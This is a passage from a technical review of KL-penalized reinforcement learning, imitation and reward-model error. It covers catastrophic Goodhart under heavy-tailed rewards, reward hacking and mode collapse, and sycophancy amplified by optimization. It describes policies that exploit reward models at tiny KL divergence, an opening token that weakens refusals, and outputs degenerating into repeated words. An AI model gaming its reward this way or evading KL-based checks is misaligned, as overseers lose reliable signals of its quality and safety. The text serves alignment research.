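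The claim that people would never behave this way again relies on the assumption about the human rate. The experiment didn't compare silence with a more complicated strategy that earned as much reward, so it can't show that silence had a low KL because it was simple. Language models' tendency to repeat patterns already in the text would explain the low KL equally well. That tendency could be one form of the preference for simple behavior that the theorem describes, but it could also be a quirk of how such models work.

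Several other parts of the theorem have no counterpart in the experiment. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian mixture, the policy doesn't wait for an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues didn't vary the amount of human data to see whether a better imitator would have allowed a larger safe budget. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the theorized failure precisely, but describe the experiment as evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice.

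In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the result to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a search finds small changes to a real image that fool the classifier. The reader suggested checking whether a conversation looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a high-level summary. A summary such as "the teacher said nothing for the whole lesson" would look odd even if almost every token after the switch was likely. The reader noted that this would need testing.

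### Later experiments on openings and collapse

The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 use other tasks, and none trains a policy under a fixed KL budget for a whole episode. But they do provide evidence about two parts of the result: the large effect of a few early tokens and the drift toward repetitive behavior.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. The divergence between the two was largest at the first two tokens of a response and small afterward. In Olmo-3-7B, training raised the probability of opening with a paragraph break and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.7 nats from the base model. In Qwen3-14B, it raised the probability of opening with "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58, which requires at least 1.2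 nats.

Such openings can change the course of the whole response. When Wang and colleagues forced the "Okay" opening on the untrained Olmo model, its accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy, but inserting it at the third to sixth gave 23–30%, which was worse than not inserting it.

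The early divergence was beneficial here, but the same mechanism can cause harm. Wang and colleagues found that opening with "Okay," and no paragraph break made Olmo refuse unsafe requests less often and give more harmful answers to them. An optimizer could therefore weaken a model's refusals with little KL divergence if the base model already gives such an opening a fair probability.

Olmo's training data is public, so Wang and colleagues could search it for the source of the opening. In one stage of the data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay". Reinforcement learning had therefore amplified a pattern the imitator had learned correctly, although models, not people, wrote those examples. A similar search could show whether silent teachers are as rare in training data as Cohen and colleagues suppose.

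Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme collapse in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They studied methods that reward a model when its answer to a math problem agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as the models began to give the same final answer to every problem. Always giving that answer guarantees agreement, much as staying silent guarantees a neutral rating.

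Ye and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, but λ was only 0.005. One point of reward therefore outweighs up to 200 nats of divergence, so the collapse is little evidence of what happens under tight limits. They prevented the collapse by excluding the answer tokens from the training updates, so the model had to increase its reward through its reasoning.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares training a coding model with and without a penalty of the same size, using rewards that measure how certain the model is of its own output. Without the penalty, the model's responses became shorter and less varied. The penalty slowed this moderately but didn't stop it.

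*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) is more favorable to KL limits. In its analysis of planning tasks, variety keeps declining without a KL term. Adding one preserves some variety if the base model is reasonably capable, but somewhat reduces training accuracy. This supports using a KL penalty against a gradual loss of variety. The penalty offers less protection against a policy like the silent teacher's, because the base model's own predictions become repetitive after a few blank turns, and staying close to them preserves the repetition.

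## Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The silent teacher's reward could never exceed 1 per reply, and the cap of exp(R/λ) on the best KL-penalized policy also requires rewards to stay below some limit R. A learned reward model often has no such limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that if extreme scores are common enough, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the imitator, with no more true utility than the imitator. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

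### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a reward distribution describes how quickly the probability of scoring above t shrinks as t grows. The distribution is **heavy-tailed** if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential. Formally, for every s > 0,

e^(st) · P(r̂ > t) → ∞ as t → ∞.

Otherwise it is **light-tailed**. If responses score above t with probability 1/t², a heavy tail, then one response in 10,000 scores above 100. With the light tail e^(−t), about one in 10^43 does, and with a standard normal distribution, about one in 10^2174. A lognormal variable, whose logarithm is normally distributed, is also heavy-tailed, although its tail eventually falls faster than any power of t.

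### A large reward for almost no KL

The central proof constructs a policy directly. Write F̄(t) for the probability that a response from the imitator scores above t.

1. Choose a number c and a threshold t larger than c.
2. Multiply the probability of every response that scores above t by the same factor, so that together they have probability c/t.
3. Scale down all other responses so that the probabilities sum to 1.

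Responses above the threshold score at least t, so they contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. For large t, the average therefore rises by at least about c. The KL divergence from the imitator is

(c/t) · ln[(c/t)/F̄(t)] + (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t))].

The second term goes to zero as t grows. The first is at most (c/t) · ln(1/F̄(t)). If the tail is heavy, then for any s > 0, F̄(t) eventually exceeds e^(−st), and the first term falls below c·s. The divergence therefore goes to zero while the gain in reward stays at c or more.

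If the probability of scoring above t is 1/t², responses above t score 2t on average, so the average score rises by about 2c. With c = 100 and t = 10^6, the imitator scores above a million once in 10^12 responses and the new policy once in 10,000, which is 100 million times as often. The natural logarithm of that factor is 18.4, but it applies to only one in 10,000 of the new policy's responses, so the KL divergence is only 0.0017 nats.

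| c | t | Share of responses above t | KL from the imitator | Rise in average reward | Largest possible rise if rewards were normal with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 20 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 10^6 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 nats | 200 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 10^9 | 1 in a million | 0.000027 nats | 2,000 | 0.007 |

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. Their construction scales the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their score distributions. This divergence is measured over the whole response, so limiting the total KL gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors.

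A likelihood-ratio cap does rule this policy out. Under a cap of 1,000, the best policy is the 0.001-quantilizer, whose responses score about 63 on average, compared with about 56 for best-of-1,000 sampling.

### Why no best policy exists

The exact solution of KL-penalized reinforcement learning weights the imitator's responses by exp(r̂/λ). Its derivation also gives a limit on every policy's reward:

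E_π[r̂] ≤ λ·ln Z + λ·KL(π||β), where Z = E_β[exp(r̂/λ)].

If rewards are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the best choice of λ turns this into √(2·KL), which gives the last column of the table.

If rewards are heavy-tailed, exp(r̂/λ) grows faster than the probability of r̂ shrinks, so Z is infinite for every λ. The limit is then useless, and the exponential weights can't form a probability distribution. The penalized reward has no maximum, so no policy is optimal. Even with a penalty of 10,000 units of reward per nat, the policies in the table score about −800, 183 and 2,000 after the penalty, and policies with larger c and t score higher.

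In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the failure of other KL-based bounds to the same kind of infinite average. In their example, n independent values have tails of the form exp(−t^θ), with θ below 1. A selector picks the highest value with a probability proportional to 1/ln n and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, the average selected value grows without limit, while a KL-based measure of how much the selection depends on the values stays bounded.

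For the same kind of tail, they prove that the average reward under best-of-n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). At θ = 0.5 this bound is (ln n)², so increasing the number of draws from a thousand to a million only quadruples it. Their theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t², for which the average grows like the square root of n.

### What the theorems assume

The six theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* make different assumptions about the error, X, which is the proxy reward minus the true utility V.

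| Theorem | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution and has a finite average | Some distributions have an arbitrarily high average reward at arbitrarily small KL |
| 2 | The quantity averaged is light-tailed | A bound on KL bounds its average, and the gain goes to zero with KL |
| 3 | As in Theorem 1, for a text generator whose reward depends only on the final text | Some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at arbitrarily small KL |
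| 4 | V and X are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and the proxy has a continuous distribution | True utility under the best KL-penalized policy grows without limit as λ goes to zero |
| 5 | V and X are independent, X has a subexponential tail, and V has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail | Among responses with ever higher proxy rewards, average V returns to the imitator's average |
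| 6 | V and X are independent, the tail of X falls faster than any exponential, and V has a finite average and no upper limit | Among responses with ever higher proxy rewards, average V grows without limit |

The first three results don't require independence. Theorems 2 and 3 together give catastrophic Goodhart. If true utility V is light-tailed but the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity while true utility ends up no higher than the imitator's.

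Theorem 4 holds because, when V and X are independent, the weight exp((V + X)/λ) splits into a factor for each, so the policy favors high V exactly as if there were no error. But the theorem needs slightly stronger assumptions than those stated. An error with an exponential tail counts as light-tailed, yet Z becomes infinite once λ falls below the error's average size. For those values of λ, there is no best policy whose utility could grow.

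Theorems 5 and 6 describe what happens as t rises when an agent accepts only responses scoring at least t, with no reference to KL. Being subexponential is a slightly stricter condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent draws from a subexponential distribution is very large, a single extreme draw is almost always responsible. In Theorem 5, a very high proxy reward is therefore almost certainly due to a huge error and gives practically no information about V.

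To illustrate the range of outcomes, suppose V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of V.

| Error | Average V as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches 1 |
| Exponential, with an average of 0.1 | Rises to 0.90 and stays there |
| Exceeds t with probability 1/t² | Rises to 0.61 at a threshold of 2, then falls back toward 0.5 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove the exponential case. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful, as in the fall from 0.61 to 0.5. For errors that follow a power law, they suggest a rough limit: selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or about the best of seven. *Take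 Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same distinction between weak and strong to AI safety.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with independent errors and up to 65,536 draws. With normal errors, true utility rose steadily. In five of six combinations with lognormal errors or moderately heavy power-law errors, utility peaked at around 100 to 1,000 draws and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose significantly above the starting level. The likelihood-ratio cap therefore prevents a low-KL policy from getting unlimited proxy reward, but it doesn't prevent selection from favoring errors over quality.

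### When the error depends on the true utility

Independence is a strong assumption for a reward model. When a response exploits the model, the same features that raise its score may make it worse than average. In that case, light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good outcome.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study utility and error that are jointly normal but correlated. For a high threshold m, the average true utility is about

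m · (Var(V) + Cov(V,X)) / Var(V + X).

They assume that V varies more than the error. Their covariance can then never be negative enough to outweigh Var(V), so true utility always rises with the threshold. Without that assumption, true utility can fall even when every tail is light. For example, if V has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each additional point of proxy reward lowers the average true utility by a quarter of a point.

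Nor is it enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal, and the error is normal when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from large errors in the middle band, so V stops growing. (They give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because responses at the top of the band need the smallest error to pass the threshold.)

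Heavy-tailed errors can also do much more harm when they depend on true utility. In another example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true utility is never negative and averages 1 under the base distribution, but large errors occur mainly when utility is low. If the error has the tail 1/t², responses with a proxy reward above 100 have an average true utility of about 0.0001. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the harm has no limit. The error has the same average and variance at every level of utility, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outcomes.

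Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true utility fell under strong optimization, but the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the fall, though they allow for two other explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors.

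### Whether training finds such a policy

Theorem 3 proves that these policies exist, but training may not produce one. In the example with c = 100, responses above the threshold appear once in 10^12 samples, so training that starts from the imitator would almost never sample one. Kwa and colleagues point out that low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think it more likely that both reward and KL would grow during training, in which case true utility might grow too.

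However, they expect trouble in some common setups, such as training that adjusts the KL penalty to keep KL near a fixed target. At a fixed KL, a policy can trade response quality against how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme the exploits are. When the proxy reward is already large, lowering quality reduces that reward less than exploiting the model less often does. They therefore think true utility would probably end up near its starting level, though they don't prove this.

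A small training experiment added an artificial heavy-tailed error to the reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared. The policy was a billion-parameter language model, and training adjusted the KL penalty toward a target. Partway through, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the completions were full of it, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The policy could approach the exploit gradually because each extra "the" raised the proxy reward. The experiment shows that training can find this kind of exploit, but not that it does so at near-zero KL. If completions like these were typical, the final policy's output was far from ordinary text.

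### No gain is different from harm

If true utility V is bounded, its average can't change much in either direction at a very small KL. The policy with c = 100 differs from the imitator by 0.0001 in total variation, so if V lies between 0 and 1, its average can fall by at most 0.0001. In this case, catastrophic Goodhart means that optimization raises the proxy reward enormously without improving true utility.

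However, if the imitator's possible harms are also heavy-tailed, the same construction applied to harm yields policies with arbitrarily large expected harm and almost no KL divergence from the imitator. And if the responses above the threshold are the ones that do serious damage, the policy has raised their frequency from one in a trillion to one in 10,000.

### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They measured the tail of the reward rather than that of the error X, because the true utility V is unknown. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, since heavy tails in V and X could cancel.

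| Reward model | Responses scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random token sequences | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B | 30,000 random token sequences | Heavier than normal, otherwise ambiguous |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat after five random tokens | Approximately normal |

For the ambiguous case, they used the Hill estimator, which infers how heavy a tail is from how far the largest values exceed the next largest. They judged the result consistent with a light tail.

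They also searched for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own output, and Llama gave it a log probability of about −1,340. Suppose a policy used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama. Its KL divergence would be 0.01 × (1,339.70 + ln 0.01), or about 13.35 nats. Its average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. (The paper gives 0.0257, which comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them, so Llama's average may have been −0.33.) On either figure, the policy gains almost no reward, even though the same divergence would be enough to sample only from the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's responses.

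Later work mostly agrees about ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues write that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on, and *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) treats the rewards for a given prompt as normally distributed. But under adversarial conditions, when Zhang and colleagues trained a policy under a KL penalty to exploit a reward model, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution.

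Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric tail model or check that their estimates were stable. Zhou measured the toxicity of model outputs, not rewards, and found that such estimates can mislead. The tail index is 0 for an exponential tail and 0.5 for a tail that falls as 1/t². With 2,000 prompts, two versions of the same model appeared to differ in this index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Scores limited to between 0 and 1 also produced apparent indices of 0.9 to 1.2, but the tails were light after a transformation removed the limits.

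Both of Zhou's examples are false alarms about heavy tails, so they don't specifically cast doubt on a finding of light tails. But an estimate can also miss a heavy tail. The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed but has an index of zero, so an estimate near zero doesn't rule out catastrophic Goodhart. A sample of n draws also gives little information about events much rarer than one in n.

### The tail under the imitator

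The tail of a reward model's scores depends on which responses it scores and how often each occurs, which is why Starling's tail looked different on random tokens than on Llama's text. For a KL limit, the relevant tail is that of the scores on responses sampled from the imitator, including any that no human would write.

Suppose the support staff's replies receive normally distributed scores with variance 1. The imitator copies the staff, except that one reply in a million is garbled. The reward model was not trained on garbled text, and its scores for such replies exceed t with probability 1/t². This flaw adds about a millionth of a nat to KL(τ||β). A test of 16,000 of the imitator's replies would have a 98% chance of containing no garbled ones, in which case the scores would look normally distributed.

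Yet the rewards are heavy-tailed under the imitator, and the construction still works. With c = 100 and t = 10^6, a policy gains about 200 points with a KL of 0.0031 nats. If every reply came from the heavy-tailed distribution, the same gain would require 0.0017 nats, so making the garbled replies a million times rarer less than doubles the KL needed. Making them a trillion times rarer would raise it only to 0.0045 nats. If the company could start from the staff themselves, a KL of 0.0031 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.08 points.

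Better imitation helps much more under a likelihood-ratio cap than under a KL limit, as it does for a single bad act. With a cap of 1,000, the garbled replies can add at most 1,000 × 10^−6 × 2, or 0.002, to the average reward, and halving their probability before optimization halves that maximum.

### Bounding the reward

Real rewards are never heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because a model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many texts, so the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

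Capping the reward at a very high value changes little. If rewards with the tail 1/t² are capped at 10^9, the policy with c = 100 still gains about 200 points with a divergence of only 0.0017 nats. A best KL-penalized policy now exists, but it isn't close to the imitator. With a penalty of one point per nat, it almost always gives a response with the maximum score. Such responses had a probability of 10^−18 under the imitator, so the divergence is about 41 nats, and the penalty of 41 points is negligible next to a reward of a billion. The true value of these responses could be anything, and the argument that a low-KL policy does little harm no longer applies at this divergence.

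Designers can set a much lower limit on the gain by clipping, which replaces every reward above some value with that value. If all rewards lie between 1 and 10, no policy within 0.0017 nats of the imitator can gain more than about 0.27 points. Kwa and colleagues mention that researchers working on Atari games clip score changes to between −1 and 1. But they warn against clipping when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

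The limit on reward has to apply to each response, because capping the benefit from the average reward instead makes the problem worse. Rare extreme scores can bring the average close to the cap, and the policy can then improve its objective mainly by reducing KL. It ends up almost identical to the imitator, with no gain in true utility.

Clipping also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization. In the parcel example, customers can't give more than five stars, and optimization still drove the true worth of the replies down to one star. Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so mapping the scores into a fixed range without changing their order doesn't change which response it picks. The rise and fall in true utility that Khalaf and colleagues describe also occurs when all proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1.

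Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, making the tails heavier by raising reward scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while preserving their signs and order. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the transformed rewards under a KL penalty. Its score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for true utility, rose and then collapsed. Penalties on Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10 avoided the collapse. Because the order of the scores didn't change, best-of-n would have made the same choices with or without the transformation, so the size of the scores must have mattered in training. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of heavier tails. The eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256, and the penalty coefficient stayed at 1, so the penalty also became much weaker relative to the rewards.

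### Adjusting selection to the tail

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose estimating how heavy the reward's tail is for each prompt and choosing responses more cautiously when it is heavy. Their method draws a batch of responses from the reference model and applies a version of the Hill estimator to the highest rewards. When the estimated tail is light, it weights responses exponentially by reward, as soft best-of-n does. When the tail is heavy, it moves toward weights that increase only linearly with reward, which correspond to a chi-squared penalty.

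"Heavy" has a different meaning here, because the method first scales all rewards to between 0 and 1. The probability that a response comes within u of the maximum is modeled as u^(1/κ), and a large κ counts as a heavy tail, meaning that scores near the maximum are common. About 32% of responses come within 0.1 of the maximum at κ = 2, compared with one in 10 billion at κ = 0.1. Catastrophic Goodhart can't occur in this setting because no reward can exceed 1.

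Hsu and colleagues estimated κ for 500 prompts from 1,024 responses each and found wide variation, which suggests that a single level of caution won't suit every prompt. They caution that the estimates are noisy with fewer than 50 responses. On math, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks, they compared their adaptive method with fixed rules. As the number of draws grew, best-of-n tended to lose true reward, and the linear weights tended to stop improving early. The adaptive method reached higher true rewards than the linear weights without best-of-n's later decline.

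The method uses only the scores of the responses it has sampled, so it can't detect an error that occurs once in a million responses. If such a response appeared in the batch with a top score, linear weights would at least make the method less likely than best-of-n to choose it.

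## An imitator and a reward model learned from the same human data

Several of the theorems on heavy tails assume that the reward's error is independent of true utility. An imitation guarantee also depends on how the reward's error relates to the imitator's error. If a company builds both models using the same staff, chats and pretrained network, the reward model may overrate the replies that the imitator gives too often, or it may give those replies lower scores.

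### How fast a set of replies grows

Let s = 1/λ be the strength of optimization, and let π_s be the best KL-penalized policy at that strength, which weights the imitator's replies by exp(s·r̂). As s increases, the total weight of a set of replies A grows at a relative rate equal to the average proxy reward within A. The normalizing constant Z grows at the overall average. The difference between the two gives

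dπ_s(A)/ds = π_s(A) · (E[r̂ | A] − E[r̂]),

where both averages are under π_s. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this rule in a more general form and use it to study why models agree with users' mistakes.

Only differences between scores affect the result of optimization. As Wahi points out, a proxy that overrates every reply by the same amount ranks replies exactly as the true reward does. If the scores in A have the same distribution as all other scores, shifted up by b points, optimization multiplies the odds of A by e^(b/λ).

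Suppose the staff never give a reply in A, and the imitator gives one once in every 1,000 chats. This adds only 0.001 nats to KL(τ||β). The table shows how often the optimized policy gives such a reply for different errors in the reward model's scores for A relative to all other replies.

| λ | Penalty of 5 | No error | Half of A gets +5, half gets −5 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
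| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.000005% | 0.1% | 92% | 96% |

A correlation between the two errors can do harm or good. At λ = 1, a spurious bonus of 5 raises A from 0.1% to 13%, while the policy stays within 0.51 nats of the imitator. The growth compounds because its rate is proportional to π_s(A). At the initial rate, A would have reached only 0.6%. A penalty of 5 instead lowers A to about seven replies in a million, making the policy much safer than the imitator.

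The errors can do harm even if they don't favor A on average. In the column with mixed errors, A has no average advantage at first, but the overrated half soon dominates. The reward model only has to make larger errors on replies no human would write than on ordinary ones, which seems likely if it has seen few such replies. If it misjudged ordinary replies just as badly, A would stay at 0.1%. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Shapira and colleagues make the related point that a few rare replies with extreme scores can reverse the direction in which a behavior drifts.

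### The same people

If the staff both write the demonstrations and compare replies for the reward model, their habits affect the policy through both the imitator and the reward. Suppose a customer wrongly insists that the warranty covers water damage. The staff agree in 5% of such chats, and when they compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing replies then score ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. Optimizing for this reward at λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 58 and raises its rate from 5% to 75%.

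In this invented example, the imitator is perfect, so it correctly reproduces the bias that the staff already show in their replies. Optimization then makes the bias more common because the staff mildly prefer it in their comparisons. If the imitator overstated the bias at 10%, the optimized rate would be 87%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a correctly specified model, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that annotators choose agreement over correction. This average can be negative even when annotators choose agreement most of the time. For example, if they chose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average would be about −0.09.

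They measured the gap on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. When they applied best-of-n sampling with the same reward models, the model endorsed mistakes more often on those prompts as n grew, and less often on the prompts where the correcting replies scored higher.

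The experiment supports the growth rule better than it supports annotator bias as the explanation. It used existing reward models and did not vary who labeled the data, so the link to the annotators depends on the theorem.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify a human preference for length. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, starting from a policy fine-tuned on annotated summaries. In the comparison data, people's preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning doubled the length of the policy's summaries, making them much longer than the preferred ones.

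### The same gaps in the data

Reward models can also share an error that the annotators never made. In a second task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the comparison data, with about the same share among preferred and rejected responses. Yet after reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the outputs for three of the five reward models, and also when training used all five together.

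A small error is enough to cause this. If the policy also started at about 8%, the odds of a list had to rise by a factor of 11.5. By the growth rule, an average advantage of only 0.12 points produces that increase at this experiment's λ of 0.05.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the outputs into regions far from the comparison data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. An imitator extrapolates too. If the support desk's log contains no chats about recalled products, neither the demonstrations nor the comparisons say anything about how to handle one. Both models' errors may then be large, but a shared gap doesn't determine whether the reward model overrates or underrates what the imitator invents. That depends on how each model generalizes. (This extension to the imitator is an inference, since the experiment compared reward models with one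 another.)

Comparing replies drawn from the imitator would fill some of these gaps. The assistant experiment used about 22,000 comparisons for its reward models, or 44,000 replies. If those replies had come from the imitator, an unhuman reply with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would have appeared about 44 times, so annotators could have marked it down. A reply with a probability of 1 in a million would have had only a 4% chance of appearing. But the replies came from a different and much larger model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that comparison data generally don't come from the policy's starting point, and that a KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors in that case.

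### The same pretrained network

Developers usually start a reward model from a pretrained language model, often one related to the policy's starting model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had the models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Using word lists validated by psychologists, they found that Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

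The underlying language models showed the same pattern. For the same prompts, Llama gave relatively high probabilities to the achievement words and Gemma to the relationship words, both before and after instruction tuning. This suggests that if a company builds its imitator and its reward model on the same network, the reward model is likely to overrate the words that the imitator overuses. But the study measured leanings on questions with no right answer, so it doesn't establish which model errs, or how far a policy optimized against either would drift.

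To separate the effect of the network from that of the data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then held steady. With a different dataset, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

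Even networks with the same architecture and training recipe pass on different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they diverged on summaries that one of them had selected as the best of 64.

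| Who scores the selected summaries (largest size) | Average score | Chance of picking the same summary |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that selected them | 2.88 | 100% |
| Another with the same pretraining | 2.63 | 43% |
| One with different pretraining | 2.35 | 26% |

Before selection, the average score was 0.67. Models with different pretraining from the selecting model scored the selected summaries 0.53 points lower than it did, while models with the same pretraining scored them only 0.25 points lower. Rescoring with a model that had the same pretraining therefore detected only about half of the disagreement.

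### One network for policy and reward

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reward is λ·log(π/β), which is computed from the policy itself, so any reply that training has made much more probable than it was under β has a high reward by definition. Checking a suspicious reply against this reward would therefore give a company no independent evidence.

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the danger with three replies, a, b and c, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain a single comparison, in which a was preferred to b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once b has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided between a and c. Training could therefore raise the probability of c, the worthless reply, from 0.1 to 0.5 without increasing the loss.

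Liu and colleagues propose adding the usual imitation loss on the preferred responses. In the example, this moves all the probability to a.

Their justification starts from a game against an adversary, who chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons but gives the policy as little advantage as possible over a baseline. The adversary can't lower the reward of replies covered by many comparisons without fitting the data badly, but it can lower the reward of replies with no comparisons, so the policy gains nothing by moving toward those. Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, the result is the same whichever player chooses first. Substituting the formula for the best KL-penalized policy then turns the game into the DPO loss plus an imitation loss on the baseline. By contrast, changing λ in DPO alone changes how strongly each comparison pushes the policy, but not in which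 direction.

For the theoretical version, the shortfall in true reward relative to a chosen policy provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The comparisons must cover what the chosen policy and the baseline do, but they don't have to cover bad replies. The set of candidate rewards must contain the true one. The bound also includes a factor of (1 + e^R)² for rewards between 0 and R. With R = 5, good coverage and the remaining factors set to 1, the bound falls below 5, the largest possible shortfall, only after about 30 million comparisons. The theorem therefore shows the rate of improvement, but not how much data a company needs.

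Liu and colleagues tested the method on two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. During training, plain DPO steadily lowered the probability of the preferred responses, and the imitation loss reduced this decline. GPT-4 favored the new models over plain DPO in 56% of comparisons for one series and 54% for the other. With 150 prompts per series, the margin of error is up to 8 points, so these results alone don't establish an improvement. Scores on two public benchmarks were also slightly higher in both series.

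The imitation loss may limit the policy's behavior even when the imitator is wrong, which a KL penalty can't do, because the loss applies to π directly. If the baseline consists of human replies, a low loss keeps KL(τ||π) small, and merging outcomes as before shows that π(A) is at most KL(τ||π) for any A that the humans never do. At 0.1 nats, the policy could do A at most 9.5% of the time. This bound is too loose for rare disasters, but it doesn't depend on β. It is inferred from the earlier bounds, and the experiments don't test it. The imitation loss had little weight in them, and one of the two starting models had learned from dialogues that GPT-3.5-Turbo generated. The loss also copies any bias in the preferred responses.

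Xu and colleagues make the best case for learning both models from the same data. They use the cloned policy's log probability as the initial reward. They assume that the expert chooses actions with probability exp(Q − V), where Q is the long-run value of the action and V is that of the situation. The expert's log probability then equals the true reward plus terms that cancel when two policies are compared. The log probability of a good clone therefore ranks policies almost correctly.

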